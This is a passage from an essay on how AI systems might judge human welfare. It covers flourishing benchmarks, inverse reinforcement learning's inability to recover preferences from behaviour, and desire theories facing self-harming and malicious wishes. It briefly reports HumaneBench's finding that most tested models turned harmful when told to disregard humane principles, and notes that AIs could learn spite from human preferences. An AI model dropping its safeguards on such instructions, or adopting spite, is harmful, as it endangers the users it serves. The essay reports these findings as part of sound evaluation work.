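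Kazeev and Phan give the example of hitting a child at home, which by their count is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. If a parent's goal is obedience by bedtime, a slap might score well by that measure. To reject the slap, an AI system has to give weight to the child's health and development, which the parent's goal leaves out. Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful answers, but such limits need some standard of harm, and so at least part of an account of welfare.

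### How the flourishing benchmarks keep score

In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark for Gloo, a technology company that works with churches and other faith organisations. The benchmark uses a fixed set of test questions to score language models on character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

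Most of this list comes from Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He chose his five main domains because people seek them for their own sake and because they are "nearly universally desirable", so what people want helped determine the list. He treated financial stability as a support for the other domains, and religious community as a route to flourishing. Gloo and the Barna Group, a research firm that studies faith and culture, added faith as a separate dimension. Gloo now credits all seven dimensions to Harvard's programme and its partner study on its *Flourishing AI Initiative* web page.

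The test has 1,229 questions, about seven in ten with fixed answers. One health question asks which hormone may explain why obesity raises the risk of endometrial cancer. The fixed-answer questions on character, which make up more than a fifth of the test, come from an older benchmark. One asks whether actions are wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". A model earns points on this question for agreeing with majority opinion, though character is the dimension where a perfectionist would least expect majority opinion to be the standard.

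For open questions, such as how to build good credit, another language model judges the reply. It plays an expert in one of the dimensions and answers 25 weighted yes-or-no questions. The scorers add up the weights and multiply by 100/32.5. A reply that refers to the dimension's principles and fits at least three quarters of them earns 3 + 4 + 5 = 12, or about 37 points out of 100. Plausibly increasing someone's lasting subjective wellbeing earns 1, or about 3 points. None of the questions is about whether the user liked the reply. Hilliard and colleagues still planned to compare the judges with human experts.

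Each dimension's score combines three parts: the fixed-answer questions, the open questions, and replies to other dimensions' questions that the judge finds relevant. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions:

S = (d₁ × d₂ × … × d₇)^(1/7)

A low score on one dimension lowers S more than it would lower an ordinary average. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in 2025, 72, although it scored only 43 on faith. Without the faith dimension it would have scored 78, so Gloo and Barna's decision to include faith lowered its score by six points. The formula also sets a rate at which a gain in health makes up for a loss in meaning, and Finnis would say that nobody can set such a rate.

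Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026) gives results for 36 models in June 2026. The best scored 83 or 84, below the threshold of 90 that Hilliard and colleagues had called "somewhat arbitrary". These scores can't safely be compared with o3's score of 72, because the scoring method may have changed. The average for faith rose from 35 in the 2025 paper to 80 in June 2026, which is too large a rise to simply attribute to better models.

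Gloo also runs a version that judges the same seven dimensions from a Christian point of view. Every model did worse on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 79 to 61, the best score was 78, and the average faith score dropped from 80 to 50. Both versions use the same headings, so agreement on a list of goods leaves much undecided about what counts as having them. Gloo also reports that between December and June its faith judge began marking many more of one model's replies as relevant to faith, and is unsure why.

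ImpactBench, which appeared in October 2026, has no overall score. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, clinicians, educators and other experts submit behaviours they consider good or bad for users, and the team adds more from existing benchmarks. The first release has 809 behaviours. For each one, a language model writes three situations, each in a teenage and an adult version. Another model plays the user and puts pressure on the system over several turns. Testing ten systems therefore takes 48,540 conversations (809 × 6 × 10). A judge model reads each conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

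The systems showed the good behaviours in 68.7% of tests and avoided the bad ones in 53.1%. They did worst on learning and skills, where they avoided the bad behaviours only 16.3% of the time. They often failed there by doing a student's thinking for her. Giving her the finished essay she asked for can count as a failure, which is close to a perfectionist's verdict. A majority of an outside expert panel agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of cases. However, the experts' agreement with one another ranged from 0.121 to 0.538 depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

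These verdicts do not depend on user approval, but MIT Media Lab lets readers decide which areas matter most to them. A parent who cares most about learning and one who cares most about privacy could reasonably choose different systems from the same results. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) says that the benchmark is not a final definition of flourishing and does not directly measure what happens to users.

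HumaneBench, from the group Building Humane Technology, tests how firmly AI systems keep to such standards. According to Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being*, it tested 15 models on 800 situations, such as a teenager worrying about her body. About two thirds of the models turned to harmful behaviour when given simple instructions to disregard humane principles.

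All three benchmarks score a model's responses. Hilliard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers would have to follow people over time to learn whether a model's advice helps anyone flourish. Researchers would also have to decide what to record, since a student who let a chatbot write her essays for a year might report more pleasant evenings and the same life satisfaction but be a worse writer.

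## Whether behaviour can show what a person wants

Anyone who defines a person's good by her desires needs a way to find out what she desires, and a machine can observe mostly what she does. Binmore avoids this problem by reading revealed preference so that "she prefers smoking" means only that she smokes. Harsanyi, Russell and Heathwood have in mind a want that her behaviour may fail to satisfy, and an observer has to infer it.

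### Many rewards for the same behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell try to recover a reward function from optimal behaviour. Their main obstacle is that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, a problem they call degeneracy. If a smoker lights up every time she can, her behaviour is optimal under a reward of 1 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, and also under a reward of 100 and 0. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that it is optimal even under a reward of zero everywhere, because then no behaviour is better than any other.

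Ng and Russell's remedy was to pick the reward function that most sharply separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, the smoker gets +1 for smoking and −1 for abstaining. This rules out a reward function that is zero everywhere, but her behaviour doesn't show that she cares that much.

The noisy-choice formula handles the zero reward better. It predicts that a woman to whom nothing mattered would smoke half the time, so a rate of nine in ten rules out the zero reward. But a new ambiguity appears when choices have later consequences. Suppose the smoker often buys a packet in the evening, and a packet lasts one day. If we subtract 5 from her reward for buying the packet, and add 5 to her reward for everything she might do the next morning with a packet in the house, she will behave exactly as before, ignoring any discount for the delay. In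 the evening the two changes cancel, and in the morning she gets the extra 5 whether or not she smokes.

So an observer cannot tell whether she dislikes the trip to the shop and finds the packet a comfort, or neither. The difference matters when an assistant can have cigarettes delivered. If she does feel this way, delivery would spare her the −5 of the trip and leave her the +5 of the packet. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem that behaviour alone determines a reward function only up to adjustments of this sort, which depend on the person's state.

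Richer data can solve this particular problem. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that watching an agent who follows the noisy formula in sufficiently different environments recovers the agent's reward up to a constant. For example, an observer could see whether the smoker cancels a free delivery. The method is useful in practice when there is enough data and the aim is modest. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences that researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved route quality by 16–24%. This success may not carry over to the smoker, because few drivers have spent five years trying to give up the route they take.

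### What the noise means

Rawat and Rust also show that economists and computer scientists arrived at the same formula from different assumptions. In the economists' version, a person always does what she most wants at that moment, but the observer can't see passing influences on her, such as a sore throat, so her choices look random. Machine learning researchers often treat the randomness as error instead. So when the smoker abstains on the tenth occasion, she either wanted to abstain or abstained by mistake. An assistant that offered her a lighter would be pestering her if she wanted to abstain, but helping her if she had made a mistake. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that two methods can generate the same behaviour while giving different meanings to the reward and the noise.

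The size of the noise is a problem too. The smoker's utility gap is 2.2 if β is 1 and 1.1 if β is 2, so she prefers smoking either way. But if β is −1 the gap is −2.2, which means that she prefers to abstain and tends to pick the option she likes less:

exp(−1 × −2.2) = exp(1 × 2.2) ≈ 9

Researchers normally exclude negative values of β. That is sensible for people in general, but this woman's smoking record doesn't support it. She has been trying to stop, so a negative β for this one choice is crude but not absurd. Watching her for longer would not reveal whether β is positive or negative. Suppose an observer starts out 95% sure that β is 1 and 5% sure that it is −1, with no view about which option she prefers. After ten thousand cigarettes, the observer's confidence will still be 95% and 5%, because both values predict the same nine-in-ten rate.

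The noisy-rationality formula can fit a person's choices well and still be wrong about how she makes them. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), any behaviour looks noisily rational under some reward function, as long as the person sometimes takes each option. If the formula is wrong, it still yields a definite reward function, but that function may not be hers.

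### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the difficulty in its most general form. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner contains all her good sense and all her biases. A pair fits her behaviour π if

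p(R) = π

The argument assumes that the observer already knows what the smoker would do in every situation, so the problem is not a lack of data. Even then, every possible reward function fits her behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and outputs her actual policy, π. Here are four of the pairs of planner and reward function that fit the smoker.

| Planner | Reward | What she wants |
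|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Nothing |
| Takes the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she does |
| Takes the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | To do anything but what she does |
| Mostly sensible, but gives in to cravings | Health counts for more than cigarettes | To quit |

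Most people would find the last pair the most believable for the woman who keeps trying to stop. When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits reproduces her behaviour, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a program for her behaviour needs only a few more lines to write out any of the first three pairs, so these are among the simplest pairs that fit.

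A few lines of code can also reverse the sensible pair of planner and reward. One minus sign in front of the reward makes her want to ruin her health, and another inside the planner makes her pursue the opposite of what she wants. Her behaviour is unchanged and the program is hardly longer, so simplicity cannot distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is much more complex than the silly ones. It would have to include, for example, the reason an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They don't prove this conjecture, but their main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because Occam's razor couldn't single out the sensible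 pair even if it were as simple as the silly ones.

One could object that the shortest program for someone's behaviour probably stores her goals and reasons from them. If so, her goals are present even inside the silly pairs. The theorem allows this, but an observer would need some way to recognise them. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker, in which Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confident manner that he has the one hand that beats hers. Someone who could read the algorithm in her head might find out which explanation is right, but only after working out which parts of the algorithm stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner.

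In physics this kind of tie would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the two researchers, observes that when two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which we use to predict. But an assistant also has to act. Suppose that supplying cigarettes is worth 1 to the smoker and hiding them −1, or the other way round, and the assistant cannot tell which. Either action may leave her 2 worse off than the alternative would have. Tossing a coin would limit the expected loss to 1, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result that no policy can guarantee less than half the largest possible loss.

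### Commitment, and coffee for the boss

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) doubted that people always act on their wants. He distinguished three motives: self-interest, sympathy and commitment (Peter and Schmid 2005, *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*). His example, quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), is someone who learns that other people are being tortured. Her concern is sympathy if the knowledge makes her sick, and commitment if she feels no worse off but thinks torture is wrong and is ready to do something to stop it.

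*Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* connects Sen's idea to the smoker. Suppose she stops because she promised her daughter she would. She still craves cigarettes and doesn't expect to enjoy her life more. Under the noisy-choice formula, her abstaining would imply that abstaining has higher utility for her than smoking, but she may not want to abstain at all in Heathwood's genuine-attraction sense.

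An economist can reply that the person prefers to keep her promises, and Hausman's broad definition of preference would allow this. This reply defends the inference from choice to preference, but it makes the inference from preference to welfare harder to defend, because she now counts as preferring some things that leave her worse off.

An observer can also mistake a means for an end. Meaning Labs, in a critique of assistance games, describes someone who makes coffee to please her boss. A robot watching her cannot tell whether she wants to drink coffee, wants the boss to have some, or wants the boss's approval. This is not commitment in Sen's sense, since she may be protecting her own job. Her motive is also easier to detect, because she will probably not make coffee when the boss is on holiday. A promise and a strong wish are harder to tell apart, because they can lead to the same behaviour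 every day.

### Putting biases into the model

Armstrong and Mindermann describe earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who built known biases into the planner and inferred a person's biases and preferences together. One such bias is hyperbolic discounting, in which people give too little weight to anything that is not immediate. In a simple version, a person divides each future pleasure or harm by 1 plus the delay in hours. Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 3, then coughing worth −8 nine hours later. When she has the cigarette in her hand, the pleasure counts for 3 and the coughing for only 8/10, or 0.8, so she lights it. A day earlier, the pleasure counts for 3/25, or 0.12, and the coughing for 8/34, or 0.24, so she decides not to smoke and pays for a course to help her quit.

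This model explains both the cigarettes and the course with a single set of values, and by those values each cigarette leaves her 5 worse off. It improves on the noisy formula, under which one or the other would have to be a mistake. But the same behaviour also fits a woman with no bias, whose tastes change when there is a cigarette in front of her. Anyone who calls the discounting a bias is judging that a harm matters just as much when it comes later. Rawls would agree with that judgement, but he offered it as a principle of rational choice, not as an observation about people's behaviour.

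Other researchers have tried to learn the planner from data. In one approach, which Armstrong and Mindermann call promising, the learner starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the person's systematic mistakes. In another, the learner studies tasks where the researchers already know the reward. It might observe the mistakes someone makes at chess, where she presumably wants to win, and then allow for similar mistakes elsewhere. The first approach has to assume that she is nearly rational, and the second that her mistakes about cigarettes are like her mistakes at chess.

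People may also still be finding out what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that her average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, it can learn at most which option is best, because she would settle on thrillers whether she liked them slightly more than comedies or ten times as much. The observer can learn how much more she likes one option than another if she follows the noisy formula, β is known, and her own estimates of what she likes converge on the truth. Those conditions are plausible for films, but the smoker has been trying to stop for five years, which suggests that experience has not brought her behaviour into line with what she wants.

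*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward function that makes a player respond roughly as the true one would, rather than for the true one itself. This is a sensible goal for predicting an opponent, but a reward function can meet it without describing what is good for the player. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about the world, which behaviour also determines only in part. For example, a woman who smokes because she thinks her brand is harmless may want the same things as a woman who has quit.

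### Speech, regret and language models

The smoker can also say that she wishes she had never started, or that she regrets last night's cigarette. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that she is content to smoke and that she is struggling to stop. If 30% of struggling smokers pay for a course to help them quit, and only 1% of contented ones do, then her payment raises the probability that she is struggling to 0.30/0.31, or about 97%. So an observer with richer data can distinguish a contented smoker from a struggling one, even if they smoke at the same rate.

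However, the 30% and the 1% come from a view about why people pay for such courses, which cannot be inferred from her smoking and payments alone. What she says is behaviour too, and the reversed pair, in which she wants to ruin her health and always pursues the opposite of what she wants, also predicts that she will say she wants to quit. Nobody believes the reversed pair, because we assume that people who complain about their own habits usually mean it.

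Writing contains a lot of this kind of evidence. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, suggest that what people write about their lives, including online discussions of career regret, may sometimes reveal more than their behaviour, which is subject to temptation and inattention. They used a written version of Russell's two films to test whether a language model had picked up what people value in a life. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans pairs of life stories, each covering work, family, friendships and death, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves.

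The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied details such as income and age at death. They compared 29,748 human choices with the model's choices on the same pairs of stories. They collected the model's choices before publishing any survey results, so it could not have copied them. Two people given the same pair agreed 61% of the time. A person and the model agreed about 66% of the time, or 68% if the model reasoned before answering.

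The model did better partly because it was more consistent. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their choice only 74% of the time. After allowing for this noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that 80% of people truly prefer the same life in an average pair, and that the model chose the life the majority prefers in 86% to 92% of pairs. The value it put on a longer life, measured in income, was within 50% of the human figure when it answered directly, but the difference was larger when it reasoned first.

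This is good evidence that a language model can encode what Americans on average say they want in a life, but it is much less helpful about any one of them. Telling the model a respondent's age, sex, family situation and answers to eight attitude questions did not meaningfully improve the results. A household system that relied on the majority view would often be wrong about someone in the 20%.

The study also needs a planner. To correct for noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that people follow their true preferences about 70% of the time and answer at random otherwise. If most readers overrate income because it is an easy number to compare, this method would count their mistake as a preference. Abdel Haq and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether the model has learned people's preferences or their shared biases. They suggest testing models on problems where researchers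 know the best answer and people often get it wrong. That would work for a problem in probability, but not for a choice between a long life and a rich one, because nobody knows the best answer.

### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Since behaviour alone cannot justify these judgements, people must share beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One might be that a choice someone regrets for months was probably a mistake. With a few such assumptions, a learner could infer much of the rest from data.

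More data therefore solves only part of the problem. It can show whether the smoker dislikes the trip to the shop and whether the coffee is for the boss. But when she smokes and regrets it, an observer has to decide whether the smoking or the regret is the better guide to what she wants, and further observation only provides more examples of both. The data still helps, because the assumption that lasting regret is a sign of error is easier to defend than a bare claim that she wants to quit.

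Not everyone shares these assumptions, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A smoker might also say that she expresses regret only because her doctor expects it. If a household system's designers say openly that it treats regret as evidence of a mistake, she can tell them that this assumption is wrong in her case. She would find it harder to object if the same assumption were hidden in the choice of a planner.

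## Desires that harm the person or others

People sometimes want things that seem bad for them, and some want things that are bad for others. Yet if welfare consists in satisfying desires, an AI system that makes the right assumptions and infers exactly what a person wants has also identified what is good for her.

The smoker's craving is harmful, but it conflicts with most of her other desires. Another woman might want to ruin her health and have no conflicting desire. A man might want children to suffer. These cases need separate treatment because a reply that addresses the craving may not address the other two.

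Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, calls a desire defective if satisfying it does not make the person better off. Critics argue that such desires exist, that the simple desire theory implies they do not, and that the theory is therefore false. Heathwood replies by distinguishing two ways something can be bad for a person. It is intrinsically bad for her if a life that contains it is worse for her than an otherwise identical life without it. It is bad for her all things considered if the life she would lead with it is worse for her than the one she would lead without it. The theory rules out satisfied desires that are intrinsically bad, but it allows many that are bad all things considered.

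### Harmful desires that conflict with others

The smoker's cigarette scored −1 because two wishes, each of weight 2, outweighed her craving of weight 3. Satisfying the craving is good for her in itself, but the cigarette is bad for her overall.

Giving in to a foolish desire seems to do a person some good, though one might object that it does none. Heathwood considers a patient who knows he needs a tooth drilled but cannot face the dentist. If the patient were going to die just after the time of the appointment whatever he did, he would be better off skipping it and doing something he enjoys. So the harm in staying away seems to lie entirely in what follows, such as toothache and being unable to eat the foods he likes, which frustrate his other desires.

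Heathwood treats most desires that come from advertising in a similar way. A late-night television viewer may badly want a vacuum cleaner that cuts hair, but no longer want it when it arrives. On Heathwood's version of the theory, a desire is satisfied only if the person still has that desire when he gets what he wanted, so the purchase does him no good. If he likes the gadget but exceeded his budget to buy it, the purchase may still be bad for him all things considered.

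People also say that such a desire isn't really the person's own. Heathwood thinks this can only mean that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. If Heathwood is right, the idea of a "true self" may apply to a smoker who has been trying to quit for five years, but it cannot apply to someone whose desires don't conflict.

### A wholehearted wish to ruin one's health

Now alter the example. The smoker no longer wishes to stay healthy or to set her child an example. She still has the craving, of weight 3, and she has a new wish, of weight 2, to ruin her health. Then

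F(smoke) = 3 + 2 = +5

F(abstain) = −3 − 2 = −5

The sum that gave the right answer before now implies that smoking is very good for her.

A defender should first check that the case is as described. If the smoker wants to ruin her health only as a means to something else, such as getting a relative to visit, the wish doesn't count in its own right. Her later desires matter too. If each cigarette brings enough illness to frustrate later desires with a total weight of 6, smoking scores 5 − 6 = −1, and hers is an ordinary case of conflicting desires. Most people who want to damage themselves are probably like this. The score stays at +5 only if she still welcomes the illness when it comes.

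This woman might still want to ruin her health if she knew all the facts. Gabriel lists several reasons why people prefer things that harm them: they may not know the effects, they may be addicted, they may give too little weight to the future, or they may want to hurt themselves. Information can correct ignorance, but it need not change a wish to be hurt. He cites David Hume's view that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any aim, including harming oneself. A vivid account of lung disease might even strengthen this woman's wish, since it would show her that smoking can cause the harm she wants.

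Heathwood reports a suspicion that philosophers who expect information to remove harmful desires are unconsciously assuming that result. They imagine an informed person as someone who no longer wants what is bad for her, which assumes that some things are bad for her whatever she wants.

Even if information removed the wish, smoking would still score +3, because nothing would oppose the craving. If information also restored her wish to stay healthy, the score would be 3 − 2 = +1. It would return to −1 only if she also came to care again about the example she sets her child. So a defender who relies on information has to predict that it would remove one desire she has and give her two she lacks.

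Gabriel mentions Kant and Parfit among the philosophers who think rationality requires valid aims as well as sensible means. They could call her wish irrational, but on their view her own desires would no longer be the final standard of her good. Gabriel also points out that people disagree about whether rationality applies to aims at all, and about which aims it would require.

### Depression and compulsion

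Perhaps a harmful desire should not count towards a person's welfare if it comes from illness. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi excludes "spurious preferences", such as those of people with a neurosis who wash their hands astonishingly often. Their behaviour may be partly voluntary, but he thinks it comes from an inner compulsion that runs contrary to their true preferences. For drug addiction, he goes by what the addict concludes after careful thought, and he takes seeking medical help as a sign that she really wants to quit.

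Harsanyi's approach works when a person has a deeper preference that conflicts with the harmful one. Someone who washes his hands until they bleed usually wants to stop, and a smoker who paid for a course to stop smoking wants to quit. The approach doesn't help with a woman who welcomes her illness, because she has no deeper preference to be well.

If depression has caused her wish but will lift in a few months, the desires she will have afterwards can count against smoking, and her case is again one of conflict. If the depression lasts for the rest of her life, there are no later desires to appeal to. A defender could still say that it has given her false beliefs, for example that nobody would mind if she fell ill. Or ruining her health may not genuinely appeal to her, in which case Heathwood's later theory gives the wish no weight. Each of these is probably true of many depressed people.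 But if neither is true of her, the defender has to explain why a desire that comes from depression has no bearing on what is good for her. The obvious explanation, that depression makes people want what is bad for them, relies on a standard other than their desires.

A system could also easily disqualify too many preferences. Harsanyi repeats a story that Freud refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly. A system that discounted every preference for pain as a symptom would have overruled him.

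### How bad the +5 is

Heathwood accepts that satisfying a wholehearted desire benefits the person who has it, however strange the desire. He tries to make this easier to accept by separating welfare from other ways of judging a life, such as virtue, dignity and achievement. We might pity Rawls's man who counts blades of grass because he achieves nothing excellent, and not want his life for anyone we love, but still agree that his life is good for him. We also tend to imagine living such a life with the desires we have now, which makes it seem much worse than it would be for someone who wanted it.

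This is convincing about the grass-counter, but less so about the smoker. If anything is wrong with her ruined lungs, it seems to be that they are bad for her, since they are not undignified and do not make her a worse person.

Heathwood could give a better reply. Illness is normally bad because of pain, breathlessness and the things a sick person can no longer do, and each of these frustrates desires. He makes a similar point about boredom, which he says always involves wanting to do something else. If she dies twenty years early, she also loses the satisfactions those years would have held. Without these harms, the example is reduced to roughly a shadow on a scan that causes her no distress and that she wanted to be there. That shadow is much less clearly bad for her than an ordinary illness would be. The +5 is a strange result, but it applies to a woman unlike almost anyone a household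 system will serve.

The view can also fault desires that don't conflict with the person's other desires. Heathwood compares himself, as a lover of Muzak, with a twin who loves Mozart. If each spends an hour in a dentist's waiting room hearing the music he loves, and their desires for it are equally strong, they are equally well off for that hour. Over a lifetime the twin may do better, because Muzak becomes boring and never inspires desires as strong as Mozart can. Likewise, the smoker might have had a better life if she had wanted other things, but that doesn't make the cigarette bad for her now, given what she does want.

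### Wanting one's life to go badly

A person can want a bad life, which is different from wanting poor health. In a case that Heathwood takes from Richard Kraut, a man who feels guilty about past crimes wants to be badly off. He finds an arduous, boring and insignificant job, and it makes him miserable. It seems absurd to say that the job is good for him because he got what he wanted.

Heathwood replies that the job is bad for the man all things considered. Every day of it frustrates many of his desires and satisfies only his desire to be badly off. That satisfaction must count for less than the frustrations, because otherwise he would not be badly off and the desire would not be satisfied.

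But what if the desire to be badly off is stronger than everything else? Suppose that at some moment the man has two frustrated desires of weight 3, which bring him to −6. He also wants, with weight 10, his welfare at that moment to be below zero. If this desire is satisfied, his welfare is

−3 − 3 + 10 = +4

which is not below zero, so the desire is frustrated. If it is frustrated, his welfare is

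−3 − 3 − 10 = −16

which is below zero, so the desire is satisfied. A desire of weight 5 would have caused no trouble, since −6 + 5 is still −1. From weight 6 upwards, the theory gives no consistent answer.

Heathwood argues that everyone faces paradoxes of this kind. If someone's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied, that desire is satisfied exactly when it is not. This paradox doesn't depend on any assumption about welfare. Heathwood suggests that having just one desire may be impossible, or that the paradox shows that nobody can have a desire like this. He expects any solution to the general paradox to work for the desire theory too.

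That may be so, but the puzzle is a bigger problem for a desire theorist. A hedonist can work out how well off the guilty man is by adding up his pleasures and pains, even if she cannot say whether he got what he wanted, whereas a desire theorist has to solve the paradox first. A program that calculated F for him step by step would alternate between +4 and −16 forever. Its designers could avoid this by leaving desires about a person's own level of welfare out of the sum. This would exclude desires by their content, but only to keep the arithmetic consistent, so the designers would not have to decide what is good for anyone.

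### When someone else suffers

Fred Feldman imagined a terrorist who hates children and wants above all to see them suffer. The terrorist spends his life on a successful campaign of terror. If this desire is satisfied and few of his other desires are frustrated, the desire theory implies that his life has gone well for him.

Heathwood accepts this but points out that the theory does not imply that it is good that the terrorist is doing well, or that anyone should let him continue. Heathwood adds that the terrorist's success helps explain our outrage, because it is maddening that such a horrible person is so well off. If cruelty automatically made the terrorist's life go badly, there would be less injustice to complain about. A hedonist could say much the same about the terrorist's pleasure, so the argument doesn't favour desire theories in particular, but it gives them a reasonable answer.

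Satisfying some malicious desires may not benefit the person, for reasons unrelated to morality. Suppose a man wants a former business partner to go bankrupt, and it happens in another country and he never hears of it. This is the scope problem again, with a hostile wish instead of a kind one. On Barrett's account, the bankruptcy benefits him only if he wanted it for his own sake, and not if he wanted it purely because he thought his partner deserved it. The terrorist's case is different because he presumably wants to witness the harm he causes.

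Some of the preferences an AI system learns from people's choices will be malicious. Economists study malice with money-burning games, in which a player can pay to destroy another player's money. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* says such preferences share a willingness to make others worse off even at a cost to oneself. The system could also become spiteful itself. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* lists inference from human preferences as one way this might happen, and suggests filtering out human feedback that could select for spite.

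### Which desires should affect a system's decisions

Harsanyi thought that some desires should have no influence on what society does, even though they may be a person's true preferences. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he argues that our obligations to one another come from general goodwill, which cannot oblige us to help one person hurt another. He therefore excludes the part of someone's personality that hates his neighbours from the moral community, while still including the person. If he is right, others have no duty to help satisfy the hatred, though satisfying it might still benefit the person who has it.

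Sen and Williams ask what makes a preference antisocial. Disappointing someone else isn't enough, since every job applicant wants something that the other applicants also want. Being directed against other people's preferences isn't enough either, since that is true of many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. Sen and Williams conclude that no formal rule captures which preferences to exclude as antisocial, and that the exclusion rests on a simple moral judgement. Harsanyi partly concedes this in a footnote, where he says that a satisfactory theory of legitimate and illegitimate interests would be a major step forward.

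In a 1977 book, which BLTC Research summarises, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin separated personal preferences, about what I do or get, from external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that a calculation that treats people as equals should include my wish to be rich and yours, but not my wish that you be poor, because counting that wish would give me some say in your life as well as my own.

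Some simple algebra shows what can go wrong. Let w stand for how well each person's own life is going, and suppose that A also cares about B:

U = w_A + c w_B

Here c is positive if A wishes B well and negative if A wishes B harm. When a machine adds up everyone's U, B's life counts once in B's own U and again, multiplied by c, in A's. If 950 townspeople dislike a worshipper from the small religion, each with a c of only −0.002, his life has a total weight of 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, so the machine would raise the total by making him worse off. Affection also distorts the total, since someone with 1,000 admirers, each with a c of +0.002, would count three times. Harsanyi's rule corrects only the distortion from dislike, unless he also excludes some wishes for others' good, while Dworkin's rule corrects both.

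The two rules also treat motives differently. If a man wants to ban the small religion because he sincerely fears for the worshippers' souls, Harsanyi's filter may allow his wish, since he bears them no malice, but it is still an external preference. A landlord who wants to turn tenants away himself has a preference about his own actions, which looks personal but is malicious. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) discusses corrections of this kind as "laundering preferences" and has a separate category for personal preferences based on external ones. An example would be wanting to live on a street without worshippers purely because one dislikes them.

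Russell treats malice as a special case and also considers giving less weight to envy. Envy matters because it is so common. Many people want the biggest house on the street, but a machine can give that to only one household.

Envy is difficult to separate from malice, however. Suppose B is ahead of A, and A loses an amount e for every unit of the gap between them:

U = w_A − e(w_B − w_A) = (1 + e) w_A − e w_B

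If e is 1, U becomes 2w_A − w_B. The scale of U is arbitrary, so A will make the same choices as someone whose utility is w_A − ½w_B, which is simple malice with c = −½. As long as B stays ahead, a machine could not infer which of the two utilities A has from how A divides money between them.

Another difficulty is that the envy can be removed in more than one way. If the machine deletes only the part about B, A is left with 2w_A, and her own life counts double because she was envious. If it deletes the whole penalty for being behind, she is left with w_A. Sen and Williams mention the general difficulty of keeping a consistent scale of utility after removing the antisocial parts of someone's preferences. Here the machine's designers would probably choose w_A, because it seems unfair for envy to earn anyone extra weight. But that is a judgement about fairness, since A's choices are consistent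 with either answer.

### The filtering dilemma

If designers exclude some of a person's desires because of their content, they need a standard for doing so, and that standard is not itself one of the person's preferences. Voting on the standard would not solve this, because votes about which of other people's desires should count are external preferences. In the town with the small religion, the vote would go against the worshippers. If designers exclude nothing, they have to accept that cigarettes are good for the woman who wants to ruin her health and that cruelty is good for the terrorist.

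The problem of malice has a fairly good solution. Designers can let a system record that cruelty would benefit the terrorist but forbid it to help him. They need a moral standard to do this, but a theory of welfare isn't meant to provide rules for how people may treat each other. The claim that preferences constitute welfare is therefore compatible with Harsanyi's filter, or Dworkin's, as long as the filter restricts what the system does and doesn't change its estimate of the terrorist's own good.

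The same approach does not work for the altered smoker. If smoking is good for her and harms nobody else, a system designed only to promote her good has no reason to refuse her. Its designers would have to change its estimate of what is good for her to get a different answer.

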